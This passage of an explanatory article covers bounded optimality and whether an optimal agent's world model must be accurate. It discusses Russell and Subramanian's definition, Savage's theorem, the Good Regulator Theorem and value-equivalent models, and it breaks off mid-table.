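# Bounded optimality and the accuracy of an agent's world model

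## What makes an agent program bounded-optimal?

Bounded optimality is a standard of rationality for agents with limited time and memory for computation. An agent meets the standard when no other program that its hardware could run would do better, on average, at the tasks the agent faces. Researchers in artificial intelligence began using the idea in the mid-1980s, and its usual form comes from Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995).

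Bounded optimality competes with a much older standard. On the classical view, a rational agent keeps its beliefs consistent with probability theory and takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely each one is. A short essay on Edge gives two common complaints about this view: people don't behave that way, and no real agent could, because the calculations quickly become too big to finish. For example, a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car isn't much use if it takes more than a few seconds.

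The classical recipe starts with beliefs, so anyone who accepts it has an immediate reason to want an agent's beliefs to be accurate. Bounded optimality depends only on a program's results, not on whether it follows the recipe, so it is much less obvious what the best program has to believe, or how much of that has to be true.

### Agents, programs and machines

Russell and Subramanian define an agent as any physical thing that one chooses to view in terms of what it perceives and does. Its agent function is an abstract table that gives the action following every possible history of percepts. In any interesting case, nobody could write this table down. The agent physically contains an agent program, which is the code that turns percepts into actions, and an architecture, which is the machine that runs the code. At each tick of the clock, the architecture M takes the program l, the program's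 current internal state and the newest percept, executes a finite number of instructions, and returns a new internal state and an action. The action may be to do nothing if the program is still working.

Doing nothing counts as an action, so the agent function depends on how long the program takes to think. Two programs that eventually reach the same answer have different agent functions if one takes a minute longer. Russell and Subramanian call an agent function feasible for the machine M if some program running on M produces it. They distinguish this from computability, which requires only that some program eventually produce the right output. Feasibility rules out far more functions because the output must also arrive on time.

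An environment consists of a set of states, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a rule for what the agent perceives in each state. Designers rarely know which environment their agent will face, so the theory uses a set of environments, E, and assigns a probability p(e) to each environment e. A utility function U scores the entire history of states. The set of environments, the probabilities and the utility function together make up the task distribution. Whoever sets the problem chooses U, and the agent need not contain a copy of it.

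With these pieces in place, every program gets a single score:

V(l, M, E) = the sum, over all e in E, of p(e) × U(the history that l produces when it runs on M in e)

Definition 6 in the paper then picks out the bounded-optimal program:

l_opt = the program l, among all the programs M can run, for which V(l, M, E) is highest

That is the whole definition. If the machine or the tasks change, the best program may change as well, so "bounded-optimal" is always short for bounded-optimal on this machine, for these tasks. The search for l_opt is also free, in the sense that V counts only what happens once the program is running. Nobody charges the agent for the years its designers spent looking. (Russell and Subramanian also define a looser, asymptotic version, which forgives a program that would catch up with its rivals on a machine faster by some constant factor.)

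### Three rival standards, and chess

Russell and Subramanian use chess to distinguish bounded optimality from three other meanings of "rational". In the example, the agent is an ordinary personal computer that plays under tournament rules against a population of human grandmasters.

A perfectly rational agent would have the best of all agent functions, including infeasible ones. At every moment it would make the move that maximises its expected points. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on the computer can play this way, because working out the best move takes far longer than the clock allows.

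Calculative rationality is a more modest standard, which requires an agent to eventually return the choice that was right when it began to deliberate. It is easy to write a chess program that meets this standard by searching the tree of moves and replies to the end and finding the move that does best against the best possible defence. But the search may take 10^50 times too long, so the program would lose on time. Russell and Subramanian say that AI research had in practice adopted this standard, and they blame it for the gap between the field's theory and the trial-and-error engineering that its working systems relied on.

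One fix is to optimise the agent's computation as well as its action. For each decision, a metalevel-rational agent finds the best combination of a computation and the action that results from it. In chess, this means examining exactly those positions that lead to the best move available before the time limit. But choosing which positions to examine is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. Approximations, such as rules that limit how far a chess program looks ahead, are still useful, but they are not guaranteed to be the best rules.

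Bounded optimality avoids the difficulty by choosing among programs instead of among moves or computations. A computer with 8 megabytes (2^26 bits) of program memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, as Russell and Subramanian count them. Only a small share of these play legal chess, but under tournament conditions one or more of them must have the best expected score. So a bounded-optimal chess program exists, though nobody knows what it looks like. It may well play some bad moves, but it is optimal because no other program on the same computer has a higher expected score.

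In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", wanted to replace the all-knowing economic man with behaviour that real organisms have the information and computing capacity to produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bounded Rationality*, he pointed out that exact calculation in chess would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. He proposed satisficing, which means setting a threshold for what is good enough and taking the first option that reaches it. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, and later gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian read Good's proposal as metalevel rationality. In their view, it coincides with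 bounded optimality only when the agent is built for a single decision in a single situation.

The closest forerunner is Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), which already contains the term "bounded optimality". Horvitz imagines an automated system in an intensive-care unit that has to estimate the probability of some condition before it commits to a costly treatment. The patient's breathing is changing fast. More computation makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is gasping for breath in the meantime. Horvitz therefore multiplies the value of the estimate by a discount factor that shrinks over time. The product rises, peaks and then falls. After the peak, the estimate keeps getting more precise but becomes less useful to the patient. If the patient deteriorates, the discount factor shrinks faster. A cruder method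 that omits some considerations but gains most of its precision early can then be more useful than a slower, more thorough one.

Horvitz calls a system bounded-optimal if it selects, from the strategies it has, the one with the highest net value for the problem at hand. Selecting a strategy also takes computation, and Horvitz concedes that someone has to cap this effort to prevent an infinite regress. Defining bounded optimality over whole programs avoids the regress, because the time a program spends deciding how to decide is part of its running time, which V already reflects.

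### A deadline, worked through

Russell and Subramanian's simplest example has three decision procedures. Each is a black box with a run time and a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its output. r1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, r2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. A program is a fixed list of procedures to run in order. At the deadline, the agent acts on the output of the highest-quality procedure it has completed. If none has finished, it gets no reward.

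If the agent knew when the deadline would fall, the best program would be the single procedure with the highest quality among those that finish in time. With 8 seconds available that is r3, and with 6 seconds it is r2. If there is instead a constant penalty for each second of delay, the best program is again a single procedure, the one with the highest quality after subtracting the penalty for its run time.

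Suppose the deadline is uncertain and equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Running r3 alone produces an answer in time only if the deadline comes after 7 seconds, which has probability 0.3, so its value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the agent runs r1 and then r2, it has r1's answer at 2 seconds and r2's at 7. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5, giving a value of 0.2, and after both with probability 0.3, giving a value of 0.5. The total value is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is higher than r3's.

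| Program | Finishing times | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| r2 | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r3 | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| r1, r2 | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| r1, r3 | 2 s, 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

Running r2 alone also scores 0.25, so several programs with quite different internals can be bounded-optimal. A bounded-optimal program can also contain parts that contribute nothing. Adding r3 to the end of the list r1, r2 doesn't change the score, because r3 would finish at 14 seconds, after every possible deadline.

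r3 gives the best answers but scores lower here only because of the machine's speed. If the machine were twice as fast and the deadline stayed the same, r3 would finish at 3.5 seconds and score 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455, while r1 followed by r2 would score only 0.375.

The example is a simplified mail-sorting machine. A camera photographs each letter, the program reads the zip code, and the machine drops the letter into the matching bin before the next one arrives, at a time it cannot predict. A correctly sorted letter earns 1 and a letter in the wrong bin earns 0. The machine can also send a letter to a reject bin for a reward of at least 0. The real sorter that inspired the example used a single neural network on a chip. Russell and Subramanian simulated a choice of 40 networks, the slower ones more accurate, and compared the best sequence of networks with the best single one. Both did best at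 about six letters a minute, where the sequence scored about 7% higher on the same hardware. At slower arrival rates, the sequence gained by running a quick network first, so that the machine had a usable answer if the next letter came early and rejected fewer letters. The sequence's lead also grew as arrival times became more variable.

The mail sorter handles one letter at a time, and the time it uses on one letter doesn't reduce the time available for the next. Often, though, an agent has to divide a single budget among many jobs, so time spent on one is unavailable for the others. *R^3-Bench* (2026) tests language models in this situation by giving them several problems that share one computation budget. Five of the six leading models covered more than half of the problems in the test suite, but only one made resource-rational changes of strategy more than half the time. Solving problems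 and knowing how much computation to spend on each seem to be fairly separate skills, and V depends on both.

### World models, and how to score them

Each procedure in the mail sorter takes an image and returns a zip code, without predicting anything about the future. Many agents do make predictions. An agent's world model is whatever in it predicts how the world will change, including in response to the agent's own actions.

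Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model precisely for environments with finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent. In such an environment, the transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A world model is an approximation to these probabilities whose error stays within some bound. Some researchers use the phrase for something weaker, an internal representation of the present state alone. A network that keeps track of where the pieces stand on a board has a world model in this weaker sense even if it cannot predict what will happen next. Here the term covers only models that predict, because an agent can plan with them.

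A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or after each history; an agent function is a policy over histories of percepts. A value function gives the expected future reward from each state for an agent that follows a given policy. (It differs from V in Definition 6, which gives one number to a whole program.) A world model can be used to compute a value function, because the value of a state is the reward the agent collects there plus the values of the possible next states, weighted by their transition probabilities and, in many versions, discounted for delay. So an agent with an accurate model and enough time can work out how good any policy is without trying it.

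A model is accurate if its predictions match the true probabilities, whether or not the agent's task depends on them. One of two common ways to measure a model's inaccuracy is by the error in its transition probabilities. If a robot's push opens a certain door 90% of the time and the robot's model predicts 80%, the error is 0.1.

The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write P for the true distribution over next states and Q for the model's. Then

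KL(P, Q) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s′) × log(P(s′) / Q(s′))

The divergence measures how much higher the model's average surprisal (the negative log of the probability it assigned to what happened) is than that of a model with the true probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. For the door, where the true probability is 90% and the model predicts 80%, it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037 using natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions changes the result. If the true probability were 80% and the model predicted 90%, the divergence would be about 0.044.

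The two measures can disagree about rare events. Suppose the door jams on one push in a hundred and the model gives jamming zero probability. The error in the transition probability is only 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because jamming does happen. A small KL divergence, however, guarantees that the errors in the individual probabilities are small too. Scoring a whole model also requires combining the figures for all states and actions, by taking the worst case or a weighted average. An average over the situations an agent usually meets can be excellent even if the model is very inaccurate everywhere else.

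### Where accuracy drops out

In the classical theory of rational choice, the probabilities used to calculate expected utility are the agent's own beliefs. Definition 6 instead uses weights p(e), which describe the environments the agent may actually face and are part of the designer's statement of the problem. The score depends on the program only through its behaviour, so two programs that behave identically get the same score even if one contains a faithful model of its surroundings and the other contains a false model or none. Russell and Subramanian intended this, writing that what matters in the first instance is what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all".

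To put the mail sorter's networks in the best order, the designer needs to know how the arrival times of letters are distributed, but the finished program needs only the ordered list of networks. The designer's knowledge has shaped the program, but whether the program itself believes anything about letters requires further argument.

Accuracy is still related to performance, though. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) points out that, "tractability aside", an agent with a perfect world model could look up the outcome of every possible action and take the best one. Tractability matters on a bounded machine, but a weaker connection still holds, in which good estimates are enough for good performance. Russell and Subramanian prove a version of this for agents that have to learn their decision procedures. If each learned procedure is within ε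 of the best one with the same run time, and each estimate of a procedure's quality is within ε′ of the truth, then with high probability the resulting program scores within ε + 2ε′ of the optimum.

Accurate estimates aren't always necessary. Doubling every quality estimate for the three earlier procedures, to 0.4, 1.0 and 1.4, makes the estimates badly wrong. A designer who relies on them still chooses the same programs, because every program's estimated value doubles too.

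Improving accuracy also uses an agent's limited resources. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) tests agents that can use some of their steps to check whether their beliefs about the environment still hold. In one comparison, when the rule for choosing what to check ignored the agent's uncertainty, its beliefs became more accurate, but it succeeded on only 8.2% of tasks, against 20.5% when the rule took uncertainty into account. The agent probably did worse because checking used steps it could have used on the task. This result is not evidence that accurate beliefs are harmful in themselves, and an agent that got the same beliefs without using any steps might have done better with them.

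A bounded-optimal program can have an accurate world model, and sometimes it surely must, but Definition 6 doesn't mention accuracy. If the best program contains an accurate model, something about the tasks or the machine must have made that model worth having.

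## What counts as the beliefs of such a program?

Under Russell and Subramanian's definition, two programs that produce the same agent function always get the same score, so if one is bounded-optimal, the other is too.

An agent that looks at the sky each morning and decides whether to carry an umbrella could run either of two programs. The first stores the probability of rain under a grey sky and under a clear one, calculates the expected loss from each choice, and picks the choice with the smaller loss. The second contains only a rule to take the umbrella if the sky is grey and a rule to leave it if the sky is clear. If both programs reach the same decisions and finish before the agent leaves the house, they are equally good by the standard of bounded optimality. It is natural to credit the first program with beliefs about rain, but much less clear whether the second has any.

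### No model, an incomplete model or a false model

The claim that a bounded-optimal program's world model need not be accurate could mean that the program has no model, an incomplete one, or a false one. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The simplest program without a model is a lookup table, which stores an action for each thing the agent may perceive. The two umbrella rules are a table with two rows. But tables grow very quickly when the right action depends on the past. If an agent has 10 possible percepts and must consider the last 20 it received, its table needs 10^20 rows, so a full table fits on a real machine only when the task is simple.

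A program can also do without a model by reacting to what it senses at each moment. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built mobile robots that connected sensors to motors through layers of simple rules, such as one that steered the robot away from a nearby obstacle. Brooks later proposed, in an essay that Richens and colleagues discuss, that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at the obstacle again a moment later doesn't need to store a prediction of where the obstacle will be. Russell and Subramanian put no constraints on the inside of an agent partly to avoid excluding systems like Brooks's, which are supposed to do the right thing without planning or reasoning.

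An incomplete model makes correct predictions about some things and no predictions about others. A robot's model might give the right probability that a push opens a door and contain nothing about the noise the door makes. A false model makes wrong predictions, such as an 80% probability that a push opens a door when pushes open it 90% of the time.

It can be hard to tell whether a program's model is incomplete or false, because the answer may depend on how the program uses the model as well as on what it stores. For example, a subway map shows correctly which stations connect, but the distances on it are wrong. If a program only counts stops, the map is an incomplete model, because nothing the program does depends on the distances. If the program also uses the map to estimate walking times, the model is false.

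### Where to look for a belief

Some programs have an explicit model, a component that takes a state and an action and returns predictions about the next state. The rest of the program uses these predictions to plan. An investigator can read off the model's probabilities and compare them with the true ones. Theorems about planning with a limited model and experiments on systems built around a learned simulator both concern beliefs in this sense. However, it would be odd to count a simulator's predictions as the program's beliefs if the program never consulted the simulator, even if the predictions were perfect.

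Other programs, including many neural networks, have no component designed as a model. An investigator can try to decode one from the program's internal states, usually by training a second, simpler program to recover some fact about the world from them. Probing experiments on trained networks and recordings from animals' brains provide this kind of evidence. Successful decoding shows that the internal states carry the information, but not that the program uses it. The evidence is much stronger if the investigator also alters the internal states and the program's behaviour changes to match. Even then, a representation of only the world's present state is not a world model.

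One can also infer a model from the agent's choices alone, ignoring its internal workings. Most behavioural experiments on people and animals do this, as does the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which recovers a model from the policy of an agent that succeeds at many goals. Like V, this approach cannot distinguish the two umbrella programs.

### What choices reveal about belief

The classic argument for inferring beliefs from choices is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage separates states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, from outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns a miserable wet stroll to rain and a very comfortable stroll to dry weather.

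Savage then puts conditions on the agent's preferences between acts. The agent must rank all acts consistently. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect which act the agent prefers. The ranking of outcomes must be the same whichever state they occur in, and the size of a prize must not affect which event the agent would rather bet on. Savage also adds some more technical conditions, for instance that the states can be divided very finely.

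If the preferences meet all of these conditions, there is a probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever act f has the higher value of

U(f) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(f(s))

Savage's probability function P is unique, and his utility function u is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit. The probabilities come from the agent's choices between bets. An agent that would rather stake a prize on rain than on a coin landing heads must think rain more likely than heads. Comparing rain with the outcomes of longer runs of coin tosses narrows its probability down further. The agent only has to behave as if it had a probability and a utility function, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) makes explicit that it need not be aware of either. In this sense, even a program with no explicit model could have beliefs.

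One obstacle to inferring beliefs from choices is that Savage's theory requires preferences over every possible act, including absurd ones that lead to, say, a wet stroll in dry weather. A bounded-optimal program only has to choose well on its own tasks, and those choices may reveal very little about its beliefs. If carrying an umbrella lowers utility by 1, getting wet lowers it by 10, and the agent always takes the umbrella, we can infer only that it gives rain a probability of at least 0.1.

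A deeper problem is that an observer who knows every preference of an agent may still be unable to tell what probabilities it assigns. Suppose again that an umbrella costs 1. Agent A gives rain a probability of 0.2 and counts getting wet as a loss of 10. Agent B gives rain a probability of 0.5 and counts getting wet as a loss of 4. Both expect to lose 2 without an umbrella, so both take one, and both would refuse if the price rose above 2.

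Another bet may not expose the difference either, because money may be worth less to B when it rains. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains. A would pay at most 0.2 for it, and B would pay up to 0.5 if money mattered as much to B in the rain as in dry weather. But if a unit of money is worth 0.4 to B when it rains and 1.6 when it doesn't, the ticket is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to B as well.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
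|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Loss from getting wet | 10 | 4 |
| Value of one unit of money in rain | 1 | 0.4 |
| Value of one unit of money in dry weather | 1 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss without an umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of the umbrella | 1 | 1 |
| Value of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general recipe. Let p be the agent's probabilities, and choose any other probabilities q that are above zero in every state. Multiply the utilities in each state s by p(s)/q(s). When expected utility is calculated with q, the q(s) terms cancel, so every act keeps the same expected utility. No one can then tell from the agent's choices between acts whether its probabilities are p or q.

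This is consistent with Savage's theorem, in which P is unique only if the utility of an outcome is the same in every state. Savage's conditions don't guarantee that. They require the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and multiplying the utilities in one state by a positive number doesn't change that order. Choices therefore identify belief and utility only as a pair. Savage conceded in a letter to the economist Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious" (Tsakas, 2023, *Belief identification by proxy*).

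Tsakas's own example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 10% chance of staying paralysed. But she may well value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If she values it twice as much in that case, her indifference implies that she puts the chance at about 18%.

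Tsakas solves this by bringing in another event, such as whether a clinical trial gave the husband a new drug or a placebo. Once it is settled whether he recovered, she doesn't care which he received. Her bets on the treatment therefore reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovered, and how likely if he didn't. If she thinks the drug affects recovery, those beliefs and the known 50% chance of receiving it are enough to work out how likely she thinks recovery is. The method still needs an assumption about what she cares about, but it is much more plausible than assuming she is indifferent to her husband's health.

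Knowing the utility function U that the designer wrote down may not settle what an artificial agent believes, because the program itself may not contain U. Suppose that U sets the loss from getting wet at 10 and values money equally in all weather, and that the true probability of rain is 0.2. If Agent B will pay at most 2 for an umbrella, an observer who takes U as given will infer that B gives rain a probability of 0.2, which is accurate. But if B's program stores 0.5, along with the other numbers in B's column, and multiplies them, an engineer who reads the code will find a false forecast. B scores exactly as well as A, because its errors about probability and value cancel.

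In a draft titled *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, the philosopher Edward Elliott holds that two descriptions can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. The opposite view is that only the choices matter and there is no fact about which forecast B "really" believes. For programs, Elliott's view seems right, at least when there is an explicit model, because A and B would behave differently if someone corrected the loss from getting wet to 10 in both programs and left the forecasts alone.

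### Does good control require a model?

A well-known theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, seems to rule out programs with no model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that controlling a system well requires modeling it. They thought the result also applied to the brain, which would have to learn by forming models of its environment.

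The theorem has three variables: the state of the system S, the regulator's action R, and the outcome Z, which S and R determine together. For a thermostat, S might be the outside temperature, R the heating or cooling, and Z the room temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

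An optimal regulator may randomise only between actions that lead to the same outcome. Suppose that in some state a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome z1 and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, z2. Always taking the action that leads to whichever of the two is more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more lopsided, which always lowers its entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. Randomising between actions that lead to the same outcome doesn't change the outcome, so the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state.

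*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a 2024 post, works through a case with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always brings about z1. In the third, it tosses a coin between an action that leads to z1 and one that leads to z3. The probability of z1 is therefore 5/6, and the entropy of the outcome is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always took the action that leads to z1 in the third state, the entropy would be zero.

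Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, and they call any such function a model. They admit that the word is loose and that one could make "practically any assertion one likes" true by adjusting the definitions. Their definition treats the system and the regulator as black boxes, so the theorem is about agent functions and, like V, does not take into account what happens inside the agent.

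Even a constant policy can count as a model in this sense. Suppose that closing a certain valve leads to the same outcome in every state of the system. A regulator that always closes the valve reduces the entropy of the outcome to zero, and its action is a constant function of the state. The 2024 post reasonably concludes that it isn't sensible to call this regulator a model of anything. A regulator can also be "good" without being much use, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F keeps the entropy of the outcome very low.

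The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state S directly. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) removes this assumption and changes the regulator's goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The regulator sees only an observation X, which may leave it uncertain about S. The probabilities of the possible states given X are the posterior. If two observations lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision problem both times and has no reason to act differently. The simplest optimal regulator therefore acts as if it had calculated the posterior and decided from that alone.

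*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to regulators that minimise entropy. Its author points out that all these theorems concern only behaviour, not internal structure. The two umbrella rules can satisfy them without calculating any probabilities. A constant policy can too, because nothing so far requires different posteriors to lead to different actions.

Wentworth adds a memory to the regulator to get a model inside it. The regulator sees X, stores some information M about it, and then loses access to X. Later it receives Y, which determines which of many decision problems it faces. It must then act using only M and Y.

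Suppose an agent reads the weather forecast in the morning, makes a note, and at noon passes a shop that sells umbrellas. The agent would pay up to 10 to avoid getting wet. If an umbrella always costs 1, the note only has to record whether the probability of rain is above 10%. If the price can be anything from 0 to 10, every forecast needs a different note, because for any two forecasts there is a price at which the umbrella is worth buying under one but not the other. At a price of 2.5, for instance, it is worth buying if the forecast is 30% but not if it is 20%.

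Wentworth proves that M must correspond one to one with the posterior under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in more than one round, and the regulator has to keep it until the decision.
- Storing information is costly, so M contains as little as possible.
- For any two different posteriors, some value of Y makes different actions best.

This result is much stronger than Conant and Ashby's, and it excludes constant policies. But it establishes only a one-to-one correspondence, so M has to carry the information that an accurate model would carry, but its numbers don't have to be right. The note could record the probability of rain, 0.2, or the expected loss, 2, or Agent B's 0.5, as long as the rest of the program uses the code consistently. The conditions are also demanding for a bounded-optimal program. If the machine has memory to spare, a program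 that copies out the whole forecast may score just as well as one that stores only the posterior. If memory is short, the posterior may not fit, and fully optimal decisions may then be impossible.

Information plays a similar role in a more recent version, from *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025), which treats regulation as compression. A good regulator makes the world's output simpler to describe, and the better it does this, the more weight the theorem gives to pairs of worlds and regulators that share a lot of information. The result needs no probability distribution over states and applies to individual sequences of outputs. But it still concerns shared information, which a regulator could have without making any correct predictions.

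*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) redefines what it means to have a model and proves that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. The agents and environments it covers are deterministic and change in discrete steps, and the agent may see only part of its environment. The observer chooses a "good set" of joint states of the agent and the environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a region that the joint state never leaves once it is inside. The observer can then interpret an agent in internal state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states that occur together with x in that region.

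Suppose a thermostat with only two internal states, "on" and "off", has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools at the same rate when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 24 degrees and on again at 20. Once this cycle is under way, "on" occurs only with temperatures from 20 to 23 and "off" only with temperatures from 21 to 24. Those ranges are the thermostat's beliefs. They are vague because the thermostat doesn't store the exact temperature it has just measured. Virgo and colleagues explicitly allow an agent to forget what it doesn't need.

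A doorstop can have beliefs in this sense too. It has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues doubt that anyone should take that belief seriously. They put a detective at the other extreme, who rules out suspects as clues come in and whose attributed beliefs reflect real knowledge of the case. Simple robots that seem to manage without a model fall in between. On this account they do have models, but these may be close to trivial.

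The theorem can't settle whether a successful agent's model might be false. Under the theorem's interpretation, the observer derives the agent's beliefs from the states in which it goes on succeeding. As long as the agent stays in those states, its beliefs about the state of the environment can be vague but not wrong. Virgo and colleagues note that other interpretations are possible, including ones in which the agent's model differs from its true environment. To show that a successful program has a false model, then, one needs to identify the model without inferring it from the program's success, for example by reading the code that the program plans with.

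## What can an optimal program's model leave out or get wrong at no cost?

Suppose an engineer replaces the explicit model that a program uses for planning. If the planner's calculations still give the same results and take the same time, the program's agent function and its score V stay the same. Any errors in the new model therefore do not lower V, even if its probabilities are very different from the true ones.

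Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out which swaps have this property. Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn how to act from rewards. Many of these agents learn a model and then plan with it. Researchers usually make the model as accurate as possible without considering how the planner will use it. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should tailor its model to that use.

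### One step of planning

Their setting is a Markov decision process, the standard description of an environment whose states the agent can see. It consists of the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), an average reward r(s, a) for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for later rewards. A model here consists of predicted rewards and predicted transition probabilities.

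To evaluate a policy π, a planner can start with any guess v about how much each state is worth and then improve the guess. For each state, it averages over the actions π might take and the states that might follow, adding the reward for the step to the discounted guess for the next state:

T_π v(s) = the average, over actions a chosen by π and next states s′ drawn from p, of r(s, a) + γ × v(s′)

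T_π, the Bellman operator of π, turns one function of the state into another. Applying it repeatedly brings any starting guess closer and closer to v_π, the policy's value function. The transition probabilities affect T_πv only through the average of v(s′), so an error in the probabilities that doesn't change this average doesn't change T_πv.

For example, suppose a robot pushes a cart, which stops at a near, middle or far mark with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If v assigns these outcomes values of 0, 5 and 10, the average is 5. A model that gives the middle mark probability 1 also produces an average of 5, as does a model that gives the near and far marks probability 1/2 each. Both false models have an infinite KL divergence from the truth, but they give the planner the same average as the true distribution.

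Both false models fail if the agent must also evaluate a second function, which has a value of 1 at the far mark and 0 at the other marks. The true average of this function is 1/4, but the false models give 0 and 1/2. To get this average right, a model must give the far mark a probability of 1/4. The first average then requires 1/2 for the middle mark, which leaves 1/4 for the near mark, so only the true model gets both averages right.

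### Why the set of equivalent models shrinks

Definition 1 in the paper generalises this. Take a set of policies Π and a set 𝒱 of functions that assign a number to each state. Two models, with Bellman operators T and T̃, are value-equivalent with respect to Π and 𝒱 if

T_π v = T̃_π v, for every policy π in Π and every function v in 𝒱.

Each policy added to Π or function added to 𝒱 adds equations that a model must satisfy. The set of models that are value-equivalent to the true one can therefore only shrink or stay the same. If Π contains every policy and 𝒱 every function, the set contains only the true model.

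Adding a function to 𝒱 excludes no further models if the function is a weighted sum of those already in 𝒱, because its average follows from theirs. Similarly, one policy for each action, taking that action in every state, is enough to cover all policies.

Proposition 2 puts a number on the shrinkage when there are |S| states and |A| actions and the rewards are known. Let Π contain m policies, none of which one can build by mixing the others state by state, and let 𝒱 contain k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The set of value-equivalent transition tables then has a dimension of at most

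|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

The dimension is roughly how many numbers in the table one can still choose freely. The formula subtracts the number of equations the table must satisfy from its number of entries. A table of transition probabilities has one entry for each combination of state, action and next state, so it has |S| × |S||A| entries. Each pairing of a policy with a function gives one equation per state, which makes |S| × mk equations. Grimm and colleagues prove that these equations are independent, so each one removes a free number.

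With 10 states and 2 actions, the table has 200 entries. Two policies and five functions give 100 equations, so the bound is 200 − 100 = 100. With ten functions there are 200 equations, so the bound is 0 and only the true model satisfies them. The number of policies matters as much as the number of functions, so with a single policy and all ten functions the bound is still 100. If that policy always takes the same action in a given state, the model can predict anything about the other action.

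The bound is loose when k is small. The probabilities for each state and action must add up to 1, so the set of possible tables has dimension 180, not 200, even with no equations imposed. A function with the same value in every state gives no information about the transitions. If no weighted sum of the five functions is constant across states, the dimension is at most 80, and nine functions meeting the same condition are enough to identify the true model.

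How many of a model's errors are harmless therefore depends on which functions the planner uses. A planner that starts from some function v produces a sequence of further functions as it works. If a model matches the true model on these functions for every policy, it leads to the same solution.

An agent's own limits can reduce what its model has to get right. Suppose a robot moves around a building with four rooms, and its program has memory for only one value per room. The program uses its model only to predict the reward and the chance of ending up in each room. Two models that agree on these predictions lead the program to act the same way, even if they disagree about where in the room the robot will be. In this sense, more model errors can be harmless on a smaller machine, though its coarse values may still hurt its performance in other ways.

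*VPFlow* (2026) is a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data. Its model is allowed to predict a state that doesn't resemble the real next state, as long as the value function assigns both the same value for the current goal.

### Right values from wrong transitions

Under Definition 1, an agent that might evaluate any function needs the true model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) sets a weaker requirement. A model is proper value-equivalent with respect to a set of policies if it gives each of those policies its true value function. Errors in individual steps of the planner's calculation can therefore cancel, as long as the steps eventually lead to the right values, whereas Definition 1 requires every step to be right, starting from any function in 𝒱.

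A kind of environment that Grimm and colleagues use in their proofs shows how much a model's errors can cancel. The states form a ring, and the agent's only action takes it to the next state. Suppose there are three states, γ = 1/2, and the only reward is 7 for leaving state 1. In the false model, each state leads back to itself and gives the agent a steady reward.

| State | True next state | True reward | Model's next state | Model's reward | Value in both |
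|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
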